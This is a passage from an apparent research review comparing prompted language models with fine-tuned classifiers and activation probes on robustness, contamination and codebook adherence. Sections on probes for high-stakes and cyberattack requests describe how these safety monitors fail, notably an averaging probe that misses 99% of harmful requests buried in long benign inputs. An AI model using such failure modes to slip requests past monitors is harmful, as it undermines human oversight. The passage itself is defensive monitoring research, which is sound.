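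| Change to the model | Needs fewer labelled examples? | More robust on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples phrased as prompts | Yes, in small samples | Yes, in small samples |
| Larger pretrained model | Yes, on all three tasks | Only on sentiment |
| More pretraining text | Yes, on all three tasks | On inference and sentiment, not on question answering |

Phrasing the training examples as prompts helped until there were about 1,000 examples for inference or about 130 for sentiment, after which the phrasing made essentially no difference.

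Some pairs of datasets didn't follow the average trend. Larger models trained on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, were less robust on the full-length reviews in IMDb. They did better than smaller models on single sentences but no better on paragraphs.

The two zero-shot models were on or below the trend for models fine-tuned with prompts. This result fits least well with the intuition that a model that has seen no labelled examples should be the most robust. One model was an ordinary BERT and the other an early version of GPT-3, so the result may reflect how badly those models followed instructions more than it reflects prompting in general. Still, it suggests that avoiding labelled data isn't enough unless the model is also good at the task.

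### The gap in 2026

In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared how well current models label social-media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna an instruction and a short description of each emotion, with no labelled examples. They also fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on each dataset separately and tested each resulting classifier on all the other datasets.

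XLM-EMO's developers had already trained it on material from two of the datasets, so its scores cover only the other eight.

| Classifier | Macro-F1, ten datasets | Macro-F1, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 0.706 | 0.680 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the target dataset | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 0.553 | 0.536 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on the target dataset | – | 0.690 |
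| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | – | 0.596 |
| XLM-EMO as published | – | 0.616 |

The gap persists here in performance on the new data, as well as in effective robustness. GPT-6 Luna scored 15 points above tabularisai encoders fine-tuned on other datasets and 8 points above XLM-EMO encoders fine-tuned the same way. It came within about a point of encoders trained on the target dataset, although the test sets were too small to rule out a true deficit of about four points. XLM-EMO performed worse after fine-tuning on a different dataset than it did as published.

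GPT-6 Luna outperformed XLM-EMO on average, but not consistently. It was clearly better on two of the eight datasets and clearly worse on one. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a dataset outside the study, it could plausibly do anywhere from 14 points worse to 31 points better than XLM-EMO.

Results against encoders trained on the target dataset also vary widely around the averages. On BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts with 1,388 training texts, GPT-6 Luna beat tabularisai by 14 points. On GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit posts with 24,802 training texts, it lost by more than 21 points, and even XLM-EMO encoders trained on other datasets did better on average. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) likewise reports that zero-shot models mostly matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but most lost on genre and topic, where the labels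 follow specific written guidelines.

The encoders Piccolo and colleagues used are small by current standards, but larger fine-tuned models also do worse when their users change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tested language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on real chatbot requests from one period, region or group of users, against the same models fine-tuned on requests that matched the test. Another language model judged the responses, and the mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average. These were open-ended requests, not classification, and the loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing responses were.

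### Whether the prompted model has seen the test

All of these comparisons are open to the objection that the language model's pretraining data may resemble the test data. A classifier trained on one forum has had no examples from the restaurant's inbox, but a language model pretrained on much of the web has been trained on plenty of messages about dinner. Its pretraining data may even include the test set with its labels, in which case it could score well by reproducing memorised answers.

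Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found evidence of contamination in models from the GPT-3 period. They tested 12 models on 16 classification tasks and compared datasets released before each model's training text was collected with those released after. On the earlier datasets, the models were much more likely to beat a program that always picks the most common label. On later datasets where Li and Flanigan found no other sign of contamination, the models rarely beat that program by a statistically significant margin. Fine-tuned models did equally well on old and new datasets, so the newer ones weren't simply harder.

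That result would be devastating for prompting if it still held, but the models are several generations old. Studies of newer models have mostly used other tasks, with mixed results:

- *ORQA* (2026) tested 15 models on professional knowledge. Fourteen did at least as well on questions whose sources postdate the model's training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on these and 59.6% on earlier ones.
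- *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) had models extract facts from news documents. GPT-5 got 86.7% right on 27 documents published after the cutoff, against 80.0% on the full set.
- *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference between word puzzles released before and after December 2024.
- *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found the opposite on forecasting questions. Accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher when the event had been settled before the model's cutoff.

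The forecasting result is the easiest to explain. If an election ended before the training text was collected, the text probably contains the outcome, and the model can recall it instead of predicting it.

The other three results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence against contamination. Not having seen a document can't raise a model's score on it, so the higher scores after the cutoff must come from differences in the material. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* attributes them to more uniform articles from major outlets. If the choice of material can change scores by 7 to 17 points, it could easily hide a 10-point contamination effect.

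A cutoff date also doesn't protect against every kind of contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for texts that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in a popular programming benchmark. Standard filters match strings of text, and each removed at most 6.5% of these duplicates.

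Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. These duplicates made up about 4 in every 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimated to be the natural rate. Scores on the other half of the benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points, so a model can improve on new items if it was trained on others constructed in the same way. Training on texts that were only similar to the test items had almost no effect.

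Taking a gain of that size, 10 points, off GPT-6 Luna's emotion score would cut its lead over tabularisai encoders trained elsewhere from about 15 points to 5 and put it one or two points behind XLM-EMO. This is only a rough stress test, because the 10-point figure comes from reasoning problems and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-6 Luna's training data contained. Piccolo and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination.

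However, their results don't look much like what memorised labels would produce. GoEmotions has been public since 2020 and is widely used, so its labels are among the most likely to be in training data. Relative to encoders trained on the target dataset, GPT-6 Luna did worst on GoEmotions and best on BRIGHTER, whose test set comes from a 2025 competition. Contamination probably explains some of the advantage on some datasets, but it is hard to see how it could explain most of it.

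### Familiar data without copied answers

A model can also benefit from having seen similar data without the answers. Researchers have studied this most closely with CLIP, which is trained on captioned images and can classify new images from a written description of each category. CLIP does unusually well on sketches and artistic renderings of objects, which many classifiers trained on photographs handle poorly, but its training data came from the web and include plenty of sketches.

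Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that CLIP correctly classified 35% of the test sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. They then removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than any image in ImageNet, the usual training set of labelled photographs, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so close matches can't be the main reason for its success.

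*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that comparisons of effective robustness can depend on which test set is treated as the "original". Researchers had used ImageNet as the original for CLIP-style models, although those models never trained on it. With that choice, CLIP models trained on a collection of captioned photographs looked more robust than ImageNet classifiers. The ImageNet classifiers looked more robust when Shi and colleagues instead used a test set from the captioned photographs.

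Their remedy is to use both. The line becomes a plane, with one original accuracy for each kind of training data:

β(x, y) = sigmoid(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

CLIP models trained on LAION, a large collection of web images, had an average effective robustness of 6 points under the old measure and zero under the new one. Their accuracy on sketches was unchanged, but it was no higher than their performance on both kinds of familiar data would predict.

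The same problem affects the question-answering results. Zero-shot models never trained on SQuAD, so their SQuAD scores lack the boost that fine-tuning gives. The line therefore predicts low scores for them on other datasets, and their actual scores fall above it. The correction requires knowing the training data, so nobody can apply it to a model like GPT-6 Luna, and Shi and colleagues left language for future work. If language models behave as CLIP does, breadth of training could explain all of their effective robustness, though their labels on new data would be no less accurate. The advantage would then depend on how well pretraining covered the new data, and would be smaller for texts that rarely appear on the web, such as a hospital's internal notes.

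## Does the advantage come from pretraining or from prompting?

A prompted model differs from a feature-based classifier in that it starts from a pretrained network and takes its rule from an instruction. If breadth of pretraining explains the robustness, as it seems to for CLIP, a classifier that learns from labels should be just as robust when it uses the same network. If the instruction also matters, the prompted model should still be more robust. Researchers can test this by starting from the same pretrained network and comparing prompting, fine-tuning, and a probe trained on the network's activations.

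The argument for the instruction is that a small set of labelled examples usually fits several rules equally well. Training then settles on whichever rule the network learns most easily, which may not be the one people intended. With an instruction, they can state the rule they want.

### When several rules fit the labels

Suppose we want to separate passages that contain computer code from ordinary prose, but in our training data every passage with code is in Spanish and every passage of prose is in English. "Is there code?" and "Is it Spanish?" both give the right label for every training passage, so they have the same training error. They give different labels only for Spanish prose and English code, which the training data don't contain. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on data like this and tested it on the missing combinations. The model had learned to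 classify passages by their language rather than by whether they contained code.

They repeated the experiment with hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 properties of text. Each property, they found, could have a single number, its feature strength, that works rather like a chess rating:

preference for A over B ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

The preference is in log-odds, so a larger gap means a more confident choice. Using strengths estimated from the other pairs, the formula correctly predicted the winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Language was among the strongest properties, while lying and harmful advice were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone trying to detect them.

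A little algebra shows why this happens in a probe. Let *a* be half the difference that Spanish makes to the average activations, and *b* half the difference that code makes. If the two effects simply add up, Spanish code sits at m + a + b and English prose at m − a − b, where m is the midpoint. The simplest probe scores a text by how far it lies from m along the line between the two class averages, whose direction is a + b. Spanish prose sits at m + a − b, so its score is

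(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

A positive score puts it in the same class as Spanish code. The probe therefore classifies by whichever property changes the activations more, even if that isn't the one we care about.

The researchers then named the intended property in the fine-tuning prompt. This usually shifted the fine-tuned model towards that property, even when the model had previously favoured a competing one. It barely changed the results of a probe that averaged activations over the whole passage. An AI system ran most of these experiments, and the person supervising it thinks there is about an 80% chance that the overall explanation is right.

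Labelled examples in a prompt can be just as ambiguous. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 examples that fitted two rules. In one set, positive film reviews had one label and negative restaurant reviews had the other, so the labels could depend on sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on texts where the rules disagreed.

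Without an instruction, the version trained to follow instructions used the less conventional rule, such as topic, length or punctuation, in 30.5% of cases on average. Telling it to use that rule raised the figure to 54.7%, slightly more than adding examples that showed which rule applied (51.6%). The instruction didn't help the version without instruction tuning, which went from 46.9% to 44.5%. Even the instruction-tuned model kept labelling reviews by sentiment when Si and colleagues told it to go by the final punctuation mark. Both models are very old by now, but the result shows that an instruction works only if the model can follow it, and that the model's existing tendencies can override it.

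### What fine-tuning does to a robust network

The trade-off between fine-tuning and robustness first became clear with images. Zero-shot use of CLIP is the closest equivalent to prompting in image classification. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs and tested it on ImageNet and five test sets with distribution shifts.

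| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the final layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost ten points on ImageNet but lowered it by almost five across the shifted sets. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on a new collection of photographs built to resemble ImageNet, but fell from 89.0% to 79.8% on paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

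ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of this. Two learning rates that produced ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart could differ by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. A developer choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would again face Condrey's validation illusion.

The remedy in the last row is surprisingly simple. Wortsman and colleagues took each weight of the original network, θ₀, and the corresponding weight after fine-tuning, θ₁, and mixed them:

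θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α to 0.5 worked well in most of their experiments. Here one network is a modified copy of the other, whereas mixing two networks trained separately from scratch gives results no better than guessing. The mix seems to work partly because the two versions make different mistakes. In experiments on the final layer alone, the zero-shot classifier was more confident on shifted images and the trained one was more confident on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the prediction where it was better.

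The averaged network beat zero-shot CLIP on all five shifted sets even though it had learned from ImageNet labels, so learning from labels doesn't have to reduce robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning had damaged something that pretraining supplied, and mixing the old weights back in restored it. Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which removes misleading correlations without removing the underlying properties. It outperformed earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks.

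### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

For language models, much of the early evidence for prompting came from comparing models of very different sizes. Researchers put examples in the prompt of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and compared it with fine-tuned encoders about one five-hundredth of its size. In 2023, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues compared the two methods on the same models in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They gave seven versions of the language model OPT, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 labelled examples each, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning.

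The examples came from two inference datasets, MNLI and RTE. The unfamiliar test was HANS, which detects models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other.

The fine-tuned models were 8 to 12 points more accurate on HANS than the prompted ones at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning led by at most three points at smaller sizes, and the two methods were about level at 30 billion. But prompting appears nine points more accurate if we compare the 30-billion-parameter model, prompted with RTE examples, with a fine-tuned model of 350 million parameters. A difference in size alone can therefore create the advantage that earlier researchers had credited to prompting. The same criticism applies in part to Awadalla and colleagues,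 whose fine-tuned models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, according to Mosbach and colleagues.

Some of Mosbach and colleagues' better fine-tuning results depend on choosing the version saved during training that did best on HANS. That requires labelled data from the new source, although 50 examples were enough to identify the good versions. A more important limitation is that the prompts contained examples and a yes-or-no question but didn't explain the task, and OPT had no instruction tuning. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that examples generalise better simply because they are in a prompt, but it doesn't test what happens when the prompt also explains the task.

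In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) also removed prior knowledge. They invented artificial languages, each a set of grammar rules for arranging tokens such as digits, and gave 18 open models example strings without instructions. They then measured how well each model assigned higher probabilities to grammatical strings than to strings one edit away from being grammatical.

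With enough examples, typically about 512, every fine-tuned model reached an AUROC above 0.99 on new strings from the same language. Prompting with up to 32 examples gave average AUROCs from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. When Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar rules, fine-tuning lost its advantage and the two methods did about equally well, but both worked only on the language closest to the original.

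In-context learning also got worse when Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to this change. What a model can learn from examples in a prompt evidently depends on its pretraining, even when the task has no meaning. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning generalised better than in-context learning, consistent with the findings of Mosbach and colleagues.

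The strongest result in the other direction comes from Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked about things that followed from them. In one dataset, about fictional celebrities, the training sentences for some celebrities always put the name before the description, and the test was to pick the name from the description. The model was almost perfect with all the sentences in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

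The fine-tuned model's mistakes fit the idea that training settles on an easy rule. Other celebrities had appeared in both orders, so their names sometimes came at the end of a sentence. The model always favoured the names it had learned to produce in that position, whatever the description. This rule worked on the training sentences but not in the test.

Prompting had smaller advantages elsewhere. On a larger invented world of 110 categories, with nonsense words for everything in it, prompting was better at reversing and combining facts, but hardly better with categories about which the documents gave only one fact. Lampinen and colleagues also had the model write out what its training documents implied, then fine-tuned it on those inferences as well as the documents. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat prompting. Fine-tuning could therefore provide the missing ability, but only when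 the training data included the inferences that a prompted model can make when it needs them.

These questions tested facts rather than classification, so the result applies most directly to long codebooks. A model can combine definitions and apply them in reverse when they are in its prompt, but it may not be able to if it was fine-tuned on the same sentences instead.

### What a probe can read

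A probe isolates the effect of pretraining better than fine-tuning does, because training a probe leaves the network's weights unchanged. If a probe does well on unfamiliar data, the network must already represent something close to the right distinction.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared three ways of getting labels from one version of GPT-4o: asking it directly, training a probe on its activations for the plain text, and training a probe on its activations for the text with a question added, such as whether the passage contained violence. Asking directly was a reasonable baseline, but probes did substantially better when they had enough training data. Adding the question helped the probe most when labels were scarce or when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they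 were conversations or weren't in English.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which probes trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B had to detect conversations where a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, while the test data came from six outside collections, including medical records and mental-health discussions. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the test data. This was comparable to medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and the probes needed about a millionth of the computation if Llama was already processing the conversation.

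Two of the comparisons hold the network fixed. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B gave a higher AUROC than using probes on its activations, which favours prompting. But with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning ranked above the probes and prompting ranked below them, which favours learning from labels. The second comparison is weak evidence because fine-tuning results varied a lot between training runs.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The probe also made some mistakes typical of word-count classifiers. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". This happened even though they had used a bag-of-words classifier to remove training examples in which words such as "minor"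 or "trivial" revealed the label. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new source improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest two plausible reasons why their probes needed this help when Tillman and Mossing's did not. Tillman and Mossing trained on real data that were closer to the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues put much more effort into their prompts. GPT-4o also labelled McKenzie and colleagues' training and test data, so their probes may have had the advantage of learning how GPT-4o in particular applies the label "high-stakes".

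### Information that the probe misses

Google found that a probe can fail badly even when the network has the relevant information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short requests and some multi-turn conversations, but no long documents. The long test inputs had a harmful request alongside a huge amount of ordinary code, and comparable harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

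| Classifier | Short requests missed | Long inputs missed | Multi-turn conversations missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 6.7% |

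The linear probe gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +10 and every other token scores −1. With 50 other tokens, the average is 4.5, above a cut-off of zero. With 900,000, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request. The attention probe instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so extra harmless text can't dilute the score. It missed only 3% of the long inputs, although its training data had included no long inputs either.

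The 99% failure therefore came from how the probe combined its evidence rather than from anything missing in Gemini's representations. Prompting avoided this problem because the network itself selects which parts of its input to use. Prompting can still fail on long inputs, though, and the smaller prompted model missed more than half of them. On multi-turn conversations, prompted Flash missed about half as many as the attention probe, but it was more likely to flag harmless questions about security.

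Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with prompted Flash, passing a case to Flash only when the probe was unsure. When Flash handled 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. A combination can only beat both methods if they make different mistakes, so the probe and the prompt can't be extracting exactly the same information from the network.

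### Asking the model to classify

Tillman and Mossing showed that adding a question can help a probe, but not which part of the question helps. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this on three open models. They added a short text after the user's message and trained a probe on the activations at the end of that text. The probe had to separate malicious messages from harmless ones across 13 benchmarks, and they always tested it on a benchmark left out of training. The figures are average changes in AUROC points compared with adding nothing.

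| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

In the third row, David and Fomin never told the models what "A" and "B" meant, yet the request helped Llama and Gemma almost as much as naming the real categories did. This is surprising because the request should not have helped if instructions work by stating the intended rule.

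The likely explanation is that the probe already gets its rule from the labelled examples but lacks a consistent place to read the answer. A request to classify seems to make the model gather the relevant information in one place, in a similar form for every dataset. On Gemma, the added text raised the AUROC of probes tested on an unfamiliar source from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen already scored 0.93 and 0.96 on that test without it, so they had less to gain.

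The effect varies by request and by model. Asking for a classification by length lowered Llama's score by 1.6 points, and Qwen gained little from any of the requests. Naming the real categories did improve recall at a 1% false positive rate, so the content of the instruction may matter more when a detector must keep false positives low. That result is noisy and comes from a single cut-off.

### Dividing the credit

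| Comparison | Credit to pretraining | Credit to prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues, image models | Most of it, since restoring the old weights restored robustness | Little, since a network that had learned from labels did better than zero-shot |
| Mosbach and colleagues, matched sizes | The apparent advantage of large prompted models | None for examples without an instruction |
| Ghosh and colleagues, artificial languages | Differences in how well models use examples | None on unfamiliar languages |
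| Lampinen and colleagues, invented facts | The ability to draw the inferences | A large advantage in using it, which better training data can close |
| McKenzie and colleagues, high-stakes conversations | Most of the probes' performance on new data | A modest advantage for the largest models |
| Kramár and colleagues, long inputs | The information that good probes recover | Finding it without a specially designed probe |
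| David and Fomin, added requests | Most of the probes' performance | Up to about four points, mostly from the request to classify |

Most of the advantage comes from pretraining. A probe trained on the same network with a few hundred good labels could probably get much of a prompted model's robustness, provided that the labels don't also fit an easier rule. Prompting matters most when the labels do fit an easier rule or when there are no labels, because only the instruction then specifies whether the target is code or Spanish.

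## How a written instruction becomes a decision rule

An instruction can settle whether the target is code or Spanish only if the model applies it, and models learn to do this mainly through instruction tuning. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether training on many tasks phrased as instructions also helps with kinds of task not included in the training.

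"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" reports an experiment in which 36 contributors rewrote existing datasets as questions in ordinary language, usually with several wordings per dataset. A pair of sentences from an inference dataset could become "If {first sentence} is true, is it also true that {second sentence}?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the answer. An 11-billion-parameter model was then fine-tuned on some kinds of task, while four others, including inference, were withheld entirely.

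The resulting model, T0, did much better on the withheld tasks than the same network without this training. It also matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. Training with more prompt wordings per dataset raised T0's typical accuracy on the withheld tasks and made it less sensitive to phrasing.

The usual explanation is that training on varied instructions teaches the network to use them. Suppose one training item pairs a review with "Is this review positive?" and another pairs the same review with "What product is this about?". The answers differ, so the network can get both right only if its output depends on the question. Sanh and colleagues stayed agnostic about why prompts help, because other researchers had questioned how much the meaning of a prompt matters.

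If the explanation is right, a model can apply a rule that was not in its training data, such as a threat rule edited to cover pets. But it has to use the definition it is given rather than the usual meaning of "threat".

### Telling the definition from the name

Social scientists classify texts with codebooks, which are written sets of categories with definitions and rules for applying them. Codebooks often define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest": one project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another excludes them. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest would produce the same data for both projects. It could still score well on each, because most protests fit both definitions.

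Researchers separate the two explanations by pairing category names with the wrong definitions. Suppose our moderators have a codebook with three categories: THREAT for messages that threaten violence against a person, REPORT for messages that describe somebody else's threat, and HARMLESS for everything else. We keep the definitions but rotate the names, so that REPORT now covers threats, HARMLESS covers descriptions of somebody else's threat, and THREAT covers everything else. In a second version, we replace the names with neutral codes.

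| Message | Original answer | Swapped names, following definitions | Swapped names, following usual meanings | Neutral codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | THREAT | REPORT | THREAT | LABEL_1 |
| Bus message | THREAT | REPORT | THREAT | LABEL_1 |
| News report | REPORT | HARMLESS | REPORT | LABEL_2 |
| Workout message | HARMLESS | THREAT | HARMLESS | LABEL_3 |

If the model labels the bus message REPORT, it has followed the definition. If it answers THREAT, it has kept the original label, and HARMLESS would match neither. Neutral codes replace the familiar names, so the score measures how well the model applies the definitions alone.

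A person might reasonably take a codebook with this swap for a misprint. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 similarly declined to answer when given plainly wrong definitions for an inference task, such as one for "contradiction" that described entailment. A model that fails the swap test might therefore still follow a sensible revision of a rule.

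### Experiments with real codebooks

Halterman and Keith tested open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on three political-science datasets. BFRS covers political violence in Pakistan with 12 categories, CCC covers protests in the United States with 8, and the Manifesto Project covers party platforms with 142. They reorganised each dataset's codebook into definitions, clarifications and, where available, examples, then included the whole codebook in the prompt.

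Four of the seven tests need no labelled data. They check whether the model returns only permitted labels, correctly labels definitions and examples copied straight from the codebook, and gives the same answers when the categories are reordered. Three of the four models did well on the definition and example tests, but all four changed some answers when the order changed.

One of the other three tests gives the categories neutral names, and another swaps their names. The two models that Halterman and Keith kept for this stage did worse on both than with the original names. The third test adds a note that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The correct label changes only when both additions are present. The models also did poorly on this test, even though it doesn't require them to accept an absurd meaning for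 a familiar word.

Some mistakes look much like those of a keyword classifier. Mistral-7B labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. It also chose RALLY for an article with the word "rally" in its first sentence, but the events the article described fitted the definition of a demonstration.

Detailed definitions do help, however. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, studied a codebook for political events that labels an activist's hunger strike THREATEN when it is announced, PROTEST when it is staged and YIELD when it is ended. Average macro-F1 across four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rose from 0.46 with category names alone to 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases.

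Reversing the order of the entries changed 21% of the answers but left accuracy at about 62%, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the change. F1, weighted by category size, was 0.52 with neutral codes and 0.08 with swapped names. The 0.08 probably overstates the problem, because He and colleagues left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, which made the prompt contradictory.

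Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B on BFRS texts together with the codebook and the correct labels, and its weighted F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. They presented this kind of training as a way to improve a model's ability to follow instructions. But a model could also reach 0.82 by learning how the annotators had labelled similar texts, while making little use of the codebook.

### An audit of definitions, names and examples

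*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility on the same three datasets, with the Manifesto labels reduced to 49. The first test used Mistral-7B before any fine-tuning, with ten different swaps of the names and 1,000 documents per dataset. I added a column for uniform random guessing to the paper's results.

| Dataset | Followed the swapped definition | Random guessing | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Invalid answer |
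|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, 8 labels | 10.8% | 12.5% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| BFRS, 12 labels | 12.9% | 8.3% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Manifesto, 49 labels | 3.2% | 2.0% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Mistral's answers matched the definitions about as often as random guesses would have. On CCC, the names clearly had more influence than the definitions, but on BFRS nearly two thirds of the answers matched neither, so the swap mostly disrupted classification there.

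A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did better on two datasets in a smaller test with one swap and 200 documents per dataset. It followed the definitions in 24.5% of cases on both CCC and BFRS, but kept the original label about twice as often. It never followed the definitions on Manifesto.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset. Ordinary accuracy, measured by weighted F1, improved in all six cases. But when the researchers repeated the swap test, all six models kept the original label more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only Llama on Manifesto got reliably better at following the swapped definitions, by 2 points. On CCC, both models got worse at this.

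So the gain from fine-tuning came mostly from learning the original labels, which fits the explanation for T0. When each label keeps the same meaning throughout training, the model can answer correctly without using the definition, and training does not penalise this.

Labelled examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues searched the training data for the texts most similar to each new document and added them, with their labels, to the codebook in the prompt. This raised Mistral's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on BFRS and from 0.40 to 0.55 on Manifesto, with little change on CCC. But taking the most common label among those examples, without using Mistral, gave 93% of the gain on BFRS and 75% on Manifesto.

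They also made the examples and the definitions disagree. When they swapped all the definitions but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. In the opposite experiment, they kept the correct codebook but swapped two common labels on the examples. F1 on BFRS fell from 0.77 to 0.46. It was 0.41 without the codebook, so the correct definitions recovered little of the lost performance.

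Our moderators may therefore need to change more than the definition of a threat. If the prompt still contains an old example that labels a threat against a dog as harmless, they should change that label too. The effect of one outdated example could be much smaller than the effect in the audit, because the audit moved names between existing categories and didn't test a change to a category's boundary.

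### Stronger models and more realistic changes

All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra used the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. The best models can evidently override a familiar meaning, so Mistral's near-random results probably do not apply to them. But one redefined word is much easier to handle than a codebook with 49 categories.

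Results were less impressive on real documents. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about commercial contracts, which often narrow the meaning of an ordinary word. In one agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Without that definition, GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong about whether a distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that wasn't on the list, but it answered correctly once it had the definition.

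Adding the definition raised its accuracy on 1,500 such questions from 78.7% to 84.0%. This corrected 163 of 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Not all remaining errors are failures to follow a definition. Language models drafted the questions and the answer key, some questions were invalid, and one answer depended on an exhibit missing from the contract.
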